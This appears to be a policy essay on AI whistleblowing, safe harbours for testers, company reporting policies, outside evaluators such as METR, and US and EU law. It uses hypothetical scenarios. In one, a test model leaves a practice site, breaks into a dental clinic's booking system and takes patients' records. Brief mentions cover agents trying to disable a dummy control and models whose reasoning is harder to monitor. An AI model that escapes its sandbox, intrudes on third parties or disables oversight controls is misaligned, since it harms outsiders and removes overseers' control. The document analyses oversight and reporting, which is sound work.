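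The law protects Nadia's complaint more clearly than her test. The Sixth Circuit said that opposing discrimination includes complaining about it to managers, colleagues or newspapers, as long as the manner is reasonable. She might therefore be free to tell a reporter that she thinks the model discriminates, but not to hand over the model's confidential instructions.

Her colleague Samir suspects that another model will break into outside websites when it gets stuck. Without approval, he gives it a hard task and an ordinary internet connection, and tells it to stay on a practice site. The model leaves the site, gets into a dental clinic's booking system and downloads 2,000 patients' appointments. Samir stops the run, deletes nothing and tells the compliance team within the hour.

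Samir's suspicion was correct, and his evidence is probably more important than Nadia's. He handled the evidence well, telling the right people promptly and revealing none of his employer's secrets. But he got it by exposing strangers to the danger he was worried about, when he could have used a sealed machine with an imitation website. Even with his employer's approval, he would still have needed the clinic's permission. A researcher's agent that entered WorkOS similarly lacked permission from WorkOS.

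Samir's motive doesn't make the clinic or its patients any better off, but it still matters to his punishment. It distinguishes him from a saboteur, and together with his quick report it suggests that he might respond to a milder penalty than dismissal, such as losing access to internet-connected agents.

### Safe harbours for outside testers

A company can't dismiss someone who doesn't work for it, but it can close her account or sue her for breaking its terms of use. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed protection against both in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

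Under the proposed legal safe harbour, AI companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows established practice for reporting security flaws. This usually means testers stay within an agreed scope, avoid harming people or exposing private data, and give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Under the proposed technical safe harbour, companies would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To prevent misuse, an independent body such as a university could vet the researchers, or companies could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

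US authorities only partly protect people who run unapproved tests with good motives. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research designed to avoid harm. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, largely because the obstacles they described came from companies' terms of service and account bans.

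In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. It covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. There still seems to be no US statute requiring AI companies to offer a safe harbour, so outside testers depend mostly on each company's promise. If an outsider repeated Samir's experiment, the AI company could forgive her, but the clinic could still sue.

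### Would the same thing work for employees?

An employee safe harbour could protect an unapproved test if the researcher ran it on an isolated machine, used no customer data, kept within a small computing budget, wrote down her reason beforehand and reported every result within a few days. Nadia would then know before she began whether she was protected, which she could not learn from either court's list of factors. Without a safe harbour, a customer may have a firmer promise of protection for testing a released model than the employee who could have found the fault before release.

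But a researcher employed by the company may have access to the weights or to a version without safeguards, while an outsider normally tests a product with its safeguards in place. The researcher may also be wrong about her machine, as Anthropic's own testers were. The safe harbour would also give anyone caught copying weights a respectable excuse, which the security team would have to investigate while the copy was still out there.

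A company could avoid much of this by letting researchers run any test that met the conditions once they had registered it with the security team, without permission from the people whose product they were testing. The test would then count as approved, and the security team could check that the machine was isolated. Someone who copied weights without registering would have no excuse. Nadia could register on Tuesday and have her result on Wednesday. Samir would have to cut the internet connection first, but might still learn what he wanted to know, since Trajectory Labs' agents tried to disable a dummy control even when offline.

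Registration has its own risk, because the company learns who is suspicious and of what. A manager who wanted Nadia gone could wait three months and dismiss her for poor work, and she would have to prove that this was a pretext. The register would at least give her a dated record of what she had tested, why, and who knew about it.

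## Whether internal reporting works, and the case for an independent recipient

Nadia's dated record protects her job only a little, and it protects job applicants only if somebody acts on it. At most AI companies, outsiders can't find out who that would be. AIWI wrote in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies, though some have released fragments. xAI has a policy but keeps it private, according to the company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). So outsiders can follow only OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's partial one step by step.

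### Two reports at one company

Imagine that Mara and Ines both work under OpenAI's policy. Mara's colleague Owen sees in the job records that she turned the monitor off on Saturday, and he reports her. Ines reports the plan to monitor only a sample of a large training run.

OpenAI counts an intentional breach of its rules on testing AI as misconduct, so Owen's report is about misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge his report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, then gives the case to an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and works out whether Mara broke a rule, then discusses the findings with the personnel department and agrees the outcome, including any discipline, with "the appropriate manager". Owen should get an update within 30 days.

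Ines has reported a safety concern without accusing anyone of breaking a rule, so the compliance team only reviews how the decision was made. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the policy's misconduct section, so she has no written assurance that anyone will answer before the run starts on Monday.

Mara therefore faces a formal investigation for switching off a monitor for one test, while the managers who chose to leave most of a much larger run unmonitored face a check on how they made that decision. OpenAI has a reason to treat them differently, since an investigator can tell from logs whether Mara broke a rule, but not how much risk is too much. Still, a company that works this way will probably be better at catching junior staff who skip approval than at correcting the managers who grant it.

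### Keeping the accused out of it

A report about a manager is harder to handle under the policy than Owen's. OpenAI checks for conflicts before it assigns an investigator, but it doesn't define "the appropriate manager", which could matter a great deal in such a case. AIWI found no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, no appeal, and no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to take it to the board's safety committee herself. Ines's report can reach the committee only if the compliance team decides to send it there.

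OpenAI's compliance team is at least better placed to handle internal reports than its legal team, which ran the reporting channels until January. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the legal team would also have to defend the company if the employee who made the report sued. AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations it had made about the old one, but it couldn't tell how independent the compliance team is from the lawyers and executives.

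OpenAI's nonprofit sits above the board's committee and is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argued in September that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access to do this, but conceded that much of the relevant information isn't public.

Anthropic names who receives reports, which is clearer than OpenAI's wording. Staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI described the policy in December 2025. Complaints about that officer go to Anthropic's president. But the officer who receives most reports is also responsible for the commitments that were allegedly broken, and the president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister.

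| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Suspected breaches of its own safety commitments |
| Who receives a safety report | Managers and colleagues in normal discussion; Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If the report accuses the recipient | Conflict check before a misconduct case is assigned | Report goes to the president |
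| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside company's platform |
| Hearing the result | Within 30 days for misconduct; no deadline for safety | No deadline in AIWI's summary |
| Appeal | None described | None in AIWI's summary |
| Checks on the system itself | None described | Internal and external reviews promised |

The narrow scope of Anthropic's policy affects both of our reports. Ines's training run is lawful, so she can't use the policy to complain about it unless it breaks one of the company's safety commitments. Unless Mara's test broke one of those commitments, Owen's report about her would fall under other Anthropic policies, which the company hasn't published.

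### Anonymity on a small team

OpenAI says it can't see the technical data that would identify someone who uses its hotline anonymously. But Ines's manager may still be able to identify her from what the report says. If four people saw the pilot runs, he has a one-in-four chance of picking her at random, and he can be almost sure it was her if she has already objected in a meeting.

She could leave out the details that point to her, but an investigator often needs them. "In 2 of 40 runs the model tried to reach outside computers" is a useful report. She would be much better protected if she wrote "I'm worried about our hacking tests", but the compliance team would learn almost nothing from that.

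A named report avoids this difficulty but can expose the reporter's identity. AIWI noticed that OpenAI promises to get a reporter's consent before sharing her identity beyond authorised staff, but only in the part of the policy that covers the European Union. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises to share names only with a limited number of people who need to know, and the company decides who they are.

### Marks out of ten

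Outside assessors have tried to score these policies, including the private ones. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* gave all five companies less than half marks: Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0.

The order of the top three means little. Anthropic scored ten for telling staff about their right to report outside the company, and zero for making its policy easy to find, because it hadn't published one yet. The institute relied partly on Anthropic's own survey answers. Google came first here, but AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that it was among the bottom three in a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems.

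The Future of Life Institute examined whistleblowing again in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Five of the nine companies scored zero for whistleblowing provisions specifically about AI safety. On governance as a whole, which includes more than whistleblowing, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

Meta's case shows why scoring a policy on its wording can mislead. The reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a memoir about working there. An arbitrator's emergency ruling forbids her to promote the book, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. Meta employees deciding whether to report something have probably heard about the fines, even if they have never read the policy.

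An internal report can still work against a manager. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in the UK, reported a manager who had boasted to clients about his sex life and shown them a nude photograph of his wife. Google dismissed him. It later made Woodall redundant. She called this retaliation, Google called it an ordinary restructuring, and an employment judge dismissed all three of her claims. Google could decide that the manager had behaved badly without weighing a disputed risk. Ines's report does involve such a risk, so her managers might accept every fact in it and still disagree with her about the danger.

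### What staff say

The institute suggests testing a company's culture with an anonymous survey, in which at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No leading AI company seems to have published such a survey.

AIWI says a large share of the insiders it interviewed didn't know about their company's internal reporting system or didn't understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size for these findings, so they are evidence that some staff feel this way but weak evidence of how many.

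AIWI is running a better survey with Coventry University. It has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say what stops them speaking up. The survey screens out impostors by asking trivia that only people inside these companies should know. AIWI has promised a report on the results. Because respondents choose whether to take part, even a large sample could contain too many people with a grievance or too few of the most frightened.

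AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 30 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. It counts fewer named cases over nearly a decade. Staff might trust internal channels less than they used to, but it might equally be that more people now work in AI or that journalists are more interested. AIWI selected the 30 cases, so we can't infer from them how often insiders speak up.

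The companies could settle some of this by publishing how many reports they receive, how many they uphold, and what share of the people who made them still work there a year later. AIWI says none of the big AI companies publishes such figures. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published some statistics about whistleblowing cases.

### Two studies of ordinary companies

With so little evidence from AI companies, both sides borrow from research on fraud and hotlines elsewhere.

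*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In healthcare, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can often claim part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of cases, against 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

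That figure is alarming, but the researchers could study only frauds that became public, so they missed the cases in which an internal report worked. Suppose 100 employees each report a problem internally. Their companies fix 90 of the problems and punish nobody. The other ten problems aren't fixed, so the employees who reported them go public, and eight of them lose their jobs. A study of the public cases would find that 80% of whistleblowers lost their jobs, although only 8% of the people who reported a problem did. The real numbers may be nothing like these, but the researchers' data can't rule them out.

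The more encouraging study is Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to AIWI's summary, it found that companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In a 2018 article based on an earlier version of the data, Stubben and Welch reported that a company whose volume of reports was one standard deviation higher (roughly, well above average) had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid about 20% less in settlements. The data came from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's hotline.

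Reports may well prevent lawsuits if managers fix problems early, but decent management could also explain the link between more reports and fewer lawsuits. A company with decent managers would probably attract more reports, because staff expect a fair hearing, and face fewer lawsuits, because it behaves better. The study adjusted for differences such as company size, but nobody can measure decency well enough to adjust for it fully. Every company in the data had also chosen to buy a reporting system, so the study provides little evidence about companies that didn't want one.

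Lawsuits are also a poor measure of success for Ines, because strangers may sue if her training run goes badly, but nobody will know to sue if it only comes close to going badly.

Figures from the SEC have a similar weakness. According to AIWI, 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their company, and 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had done so. These percentages describe different groups. If they described the same group, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the rest ((0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3), but the true ratio could be much higher or lower. It is believable that people who report internally face more retaliation, because an employer can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about.

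### A recipient who can keep a secret

Ines can tell her company, which has an interest in the answer, or the public, which includes the company's competitors. Supporters of an independent recipient think she should also be able to tell a body that is outside the company's management, understands the technology, and has promised to keep the company's secrets.

A neutral recipient bound to confidentiality would greatly weaken both the company's best argument against disclosure, that secrets leak, and the employee's best argument for going public, that nobody neutral will look at her evidence. The company might still prefer no disclosure and the employee might still prefer to go public, but each would have less of an excuse for insisting on it. The aviation scheme that sends pilots' reports to NASA already works partly on this principle.

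An independent recipient could also compare reports. Suppose five researchers have seen the same worrying result, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it alone. The chance that anyone does is about 23%. Now suppose each can lodge a sealed report that the recipient opens only if a second one arrives, and that this raises each researcher's chance of reporting to 40%. If they decide independently, the chance of at least two reports is about 66%. Legal scholars call this kind of arrangement an information escrow. Its weakness is that if only one person has noticed a danger, the recipient never opens the report.

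Owen usually wouldn't need an independent recipient. Managers have good reason to investigate a junior colleague's unapproved experiment, and an outside evaluator would be an odd place to report it. The independent recipient matters for Ines, and for Owen if the head of the lab is the one who skipped approval.

Regulators are the most obvious candidates. OpenAI's policy already allows reports to them, and the California Attorney General's hotline takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. Regulators can often demand documents, and the company can't end their access when it dislikes their questions. But they can generally act only when somebody may have broken a law, and Ines's run is lawful. They may also take months to find someone who can read her logs.

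A lawyer or advice service is a good place for Ines to start, but neither can get the run postponed. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious, and helps insiders find free ones. An independent lawyer has to keep Ines's secrets and act in her interest, while the company's lawyers act for the company. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously put questions to independent technical experts without revealing confidential information. An expert who can't see her evidence can tell her whether that kind of behaviour would be dangerous in general, but not whether she has misread the logs.

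Companies don't always welcome such groups. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which didn't name the company.

### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator who already works inside the company could read Ines's logs that afternoon. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, including company hardware, office space and internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

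METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing part of a risk report at this level.
- Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly.
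- Those at the top level have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

For someone in Ines's position, a provision about ordinary conversation may matter more than the publication rights. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An Anthropic researcher who shows METR a worrying transcript is therefore doing something her employer encourages. At a company without such a provision, a researcher has to work out for herself whether the same conversation would breach confidentiality.

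Anthropic made METR an evaluator, though, and didn't set it up to receive complaints. METR has no stated duty to investigate what an employee tells it, to keep her name from the company or to tell her what it found. These duties would be fairly easy to add. Without them, Ines would have to trust the person she spoke to.

### What METR may not see

The six METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (a model's internal design). Few people would object to excluding customer data. Excluding privileged material could be a problem, because a company can bring its lawyers into an internal investigation and then treat much of what they write as privileged.

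Excluding architecture is the most troublesome for safety. Today's leading models write out much of their reasoning in words before they act, and people can read it to check what a model is doing. This summer, some AI company staff discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Such a model might be more capable and much harder to monitor. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had raised this concern inside the company.

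A researcher with the same worry at Anthropic could presumably tell METR that a new model's written reasoning no longer explains what it does. METR could test that from outside by comparing the reasoning with the model's behaviour. But she couldn't explain which design change had caused the problem, or warn METR that the next model would have more of it. METR would have to wait for a model to misbehave before it could look into a danger the researcher had foreseen.

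Anthropic has an understandable reason for the exclusion. It told staff that architectures have a high risk of leaking, and a competitor could gain a great deal from a single sentence about one. METR also works with several AI companies, and its employees may later join one of them. A company could reduce the risk by telling only one or two named reviewers about architecture and barring them from working for competitors for a few years afterwards. Financial firms often impose similar bans, though they usually have to pay for them.

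### OpenAI's pilot

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to The Wall Street Journal.

A company may redact findings for reasons other than hiding something embarrassing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need its approval to publish results from before a model's release, so that it can protect confidential information. It cited an earlier report in which METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. METR was also free to say that the pilot's findings had been cut, so readers at least know to be careful.

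However, redactions are a particular problem for an employee who has passed information to an evaluator. Her evidence is probably the most specific in the report, so it is the most likely to contain a secret. If the company removes it, METR's general conclusion may remain without the detail that would have persuaded readers. The company will also see what METR knows when it reads the draft, and may be able to work out who told METR.

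Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted more control than this. Reuters reported that they had sought significant power over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It also reported that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

### Can an evaluator afford to annoy the company?

METR takes no payment for assessing companies' risks, but it accepts free computing credits from them and needs the access they give it to their models for most of its work. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report one year may not be chosen the next. This can affect even an honest evaluator's report, if the evaluator gives way to the company on a few doubtful sentences.

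Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking, where supervisors place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic's promise not to veto findings has some value, since breaking it would be public and embarrassing, but embarrassment is a weaker deterrent than the threat of losing a banking licence. A law could require large developers to admit a qualified evaluator and let a public body choose which one. Anthropic would then gain much less by getting rid of METR.

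Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a different complaint in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right, which is a good reason to let staff talk to them. They can read the 40 transcripts that Ines tells them to open, even though they can't read everything a frontier developer produces.

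### Will anyone talk to them?

Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is in dispute with OpenAI and has no survey to support this claim, but his dismissal would make many people cautious. OpenAI says it didn't dismiss him for raising safety concerns. An employee who believes OpenAI may still avoid evaluators because she can't tell exactly what she is allowed to tell them. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

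Clear rules would help with that, but they wouldn't help someone whose manager sees her walk into METR's office, or whose messages to METR pass through the company's systems. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow it to interview staff in private. How it chooses them would matter a lot, because if METR speaks only to people who ask for a meeting, everyone it meets is under suspicion. If it interviews all 40 people in a department for half an hour each, Ines can describe her pilot runs and her manager will know only that she was one of the 40.

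METR could then check her account against the logs and write in its assessment that the company plans to leave most of the run unwatched. It couldn't stop the run itself, and to have any chance of getting it stopped before Monday, it would need the company's advance permission to report an urgent danger to a regulator.

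## What the law protects

In much of the United States, Ines's employer could lawfully dismiss her for showing her pilot runs to a regulator. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and no law forbids her company from monitoring only a sample of a training run.

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of vested OpenAI equity by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law offered him little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help him or the other signatories of the Right to Warn letter because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

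By December 2026 California protected some safety staff who report dangers that are lawful, while a federal bill that would widen this protection was stalled in Congress. New York, Illinois and the UK protect reports of some lawful dangers under their general employment laws. The European Union has mainly responded by making more of these dangers illegal.

### Reporting a broken law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who give information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. She doesn't have to be right. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, which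 matters to safety researchers because they often find dangers in the course of their work.

The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal. CSU Dominguez Hills tells its staff that an employer who retaliates may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages and a penalty. Mara, who declined to sign a launch's safety summary, could use this protection only if signing would have broken a law.

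According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, section 1102.5 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to probe models for weaknesses and run safety evaluations.

Two federal rules help people whose employers try to silence them by contract. The first, from the SEC, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's departure agreements in 2024 relied on this rule. It covers dangerous AI only indirectly, because an unsafe model doesn't breach securities law, though lying to investors about its safety may. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the SEC has already settled charges against two investment advisers over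 their claims to use AI.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity from trade-secret claims and prosecutions if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity doesn't cover telling an evaluator or a journalist, or other illegal acts such as breaking into a system to get the material. It also doesn't protect a worker from dismissal, so she may still need section 1102.5 to keep her job.

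### What SB 53 added

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. In late January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies have probably passed both thresholds since.

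SB 53 helps whistleblowers partly by making some bad safety practices illegal. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must publish a report before they release a new or substantially changed model, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a company breaks one of these rules, any of its employees in California may report it under section 1102.5.

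This could help Ines more than the part of SB 53 written for whistleblowers. Monitoring only a sample may break state law if her company's published framework promises full monitoring of high-risk training runs, but probably doesn't if the framework leaves the amount of monitoring to the safety committee. A company can therefore reduce what its staff may report by promising less in its framework.

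### Which dangers count

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger when nobody has broken a law. The report must concern a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, according to the section that FindLaw reproduces. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do at least one of these things:

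- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The size requirement leads to strange results. A danger certain to kill 40 people and hurt nobody else isn't a catastrophic risk, but a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people might be if a court thinks 1% is "material", even though the expected toll is only ten. An employee has to guess what a court would decide before she speaks. LawAI points out that no other state's law of this kind has such a high threshold, and that hundreds of deaths might not qualify if they happened separately. A cyberattack doesn't count, however large, if a person ordered the model to carry it out.

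Ines's model tried to reach outside computers, so her report concerns the kind of behaviour the law covers. But she would also need reasonable cause to believe that the larger run could do more than $1 billion of damage, and two attempts in 40 pilot runs are little evidence of how much it could do.

### Who may report, and to whom

Under SB 53, only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. FindLaw's page of definitions defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators narrowed the group with late amendments. It is unclear how narrow it now is. The theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so LawAI thinks the definition might include anyone who works on information security. A court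 could equally limit it to the few people who manage catastrophic risks. Ines, who builds hacking exercises for a model, might be covered, but Theo, who maintains the payroll software, almost certainly isn't.

A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has authority to look into the problem. "Federal authority" might not include members of Congress. Evaluators, journalists and the public aren't on the list, even when the danger is imminent.

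Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with the company's officers and directors, except any accused in the report. These requirements address two gaps in OpenAI's written policy, which sets no deadline for answering a safety concern and lets the compliance team decide what reaches the board's committee. Monthly updates would be too slow for Ines, whose training run starts on Monday.

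An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. An employee who is sincere but careless could therefore use the channel correctly, have her identity leak, and lose her job with no claim under SB 53.

California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports to the Attorney General from public-records requests, so a report is unlikely to reach a competitor. But it isn't clear what the Attorney General would do with one. LawAI found that the office has no clear mandate to act on risks when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal agency has established authority over such risks.

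The penalties for retaliation are small. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about ten minutes. National Law Review mentions penalties of up to $1 million when discussing these protections, but LawAI is probably right that this limit applies to SB 53's transparency rules.

A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat to the company. SB 53 lets a court award her lawyers' fees and issue a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. The section on retaliation doesn't mention damages, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicted more litigation over the omission. LawAI and National Law Review think employees can claim damages.

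### The bill in Congress

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

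The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Ines could argue that her company had failed to respond appropriately to her evidence, and she wouldn't have to show that it had broken any other law. She could take her report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, her manager, or a colleague with authority to act. The bill would probably also have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security, if board members count as people working for the company, but it wouldn't have covered the document he shared with three outside researchers.

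Under the bill, a worker who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay, with interest. Her employer could not make her sign these rights away or take the dispute to private arbitration. However, the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so an employer could argue that it does not cover a worker who hacked into a colleague's account and sent the contents to Congress.

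Under the bill, a worker would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and the aviation law whose procedures the bill borrows allows only 90 days for that. To sue in court, she would have to file within three years of learning the important facts, with an outer limit of six years. Legal 500 says that the bill would give workers six years to bring a claim, but someone who relied on that could easily miss the earlier deadlines.

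Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A matching House bill had six Democratic cosponsors and one Republican, according to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025). In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the Senate bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

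Other federal proposals could weaken state protections. A House draft of June 2026 combined new whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws about developing models (Semafor, *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*). Its authors later split it up. One of the pieces, the FRONTIER Act, would put the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws under federal control, according to Rep. Trahan's office, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As introduced, the act would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that her Republican co-author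 had not yet agreed to her changes.

If Congress replaced California's transparency rules with federal ones, Californian staff would still be protected when reporting a company for breaking the new rules, because Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law. It is less clear what would happen to SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't seem to include whistleblower protections. Staff in New York can instead use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects a worker who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Serious danger to one person can be enough. The section also protects many independent contractors.

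On paper, Ines would be better off in New York than in California, because she wouldn't have to prove that she was a covered employee or that the damage could pass $1 billion. She could complain to a supervisor or a public body, but before going to a public body she would normally have to try to tell her employer and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She could skip this step if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that her supervisor already knew and wouldn't act. Ines has told everyone up to the board's committee, so the requirement to tell her employer first shouldn't be a problem for her.

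Since January 2025, an amendment to the Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They may report the conduct to a government agency, or to a supervisor, officer or board member.

### The European Union and the UK

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a whistleblower's report. California doesn't protect relatives, which LawAI regrets because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

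The directive mainly covers breaches of law, but also conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking it. This is less of a limitation because the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A decision to leave most of a risky training run unmonitored might breach the duty to reduce risks. If it did, Ines could report it without proving how many people it might kill.

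She could report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. Since November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has run an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask follow-up questions. Anyone with a connection to a model provider can use it, including someone in San Francisco. But the directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it probably wouldn't help her if her Californian employer found out and dismissed her.

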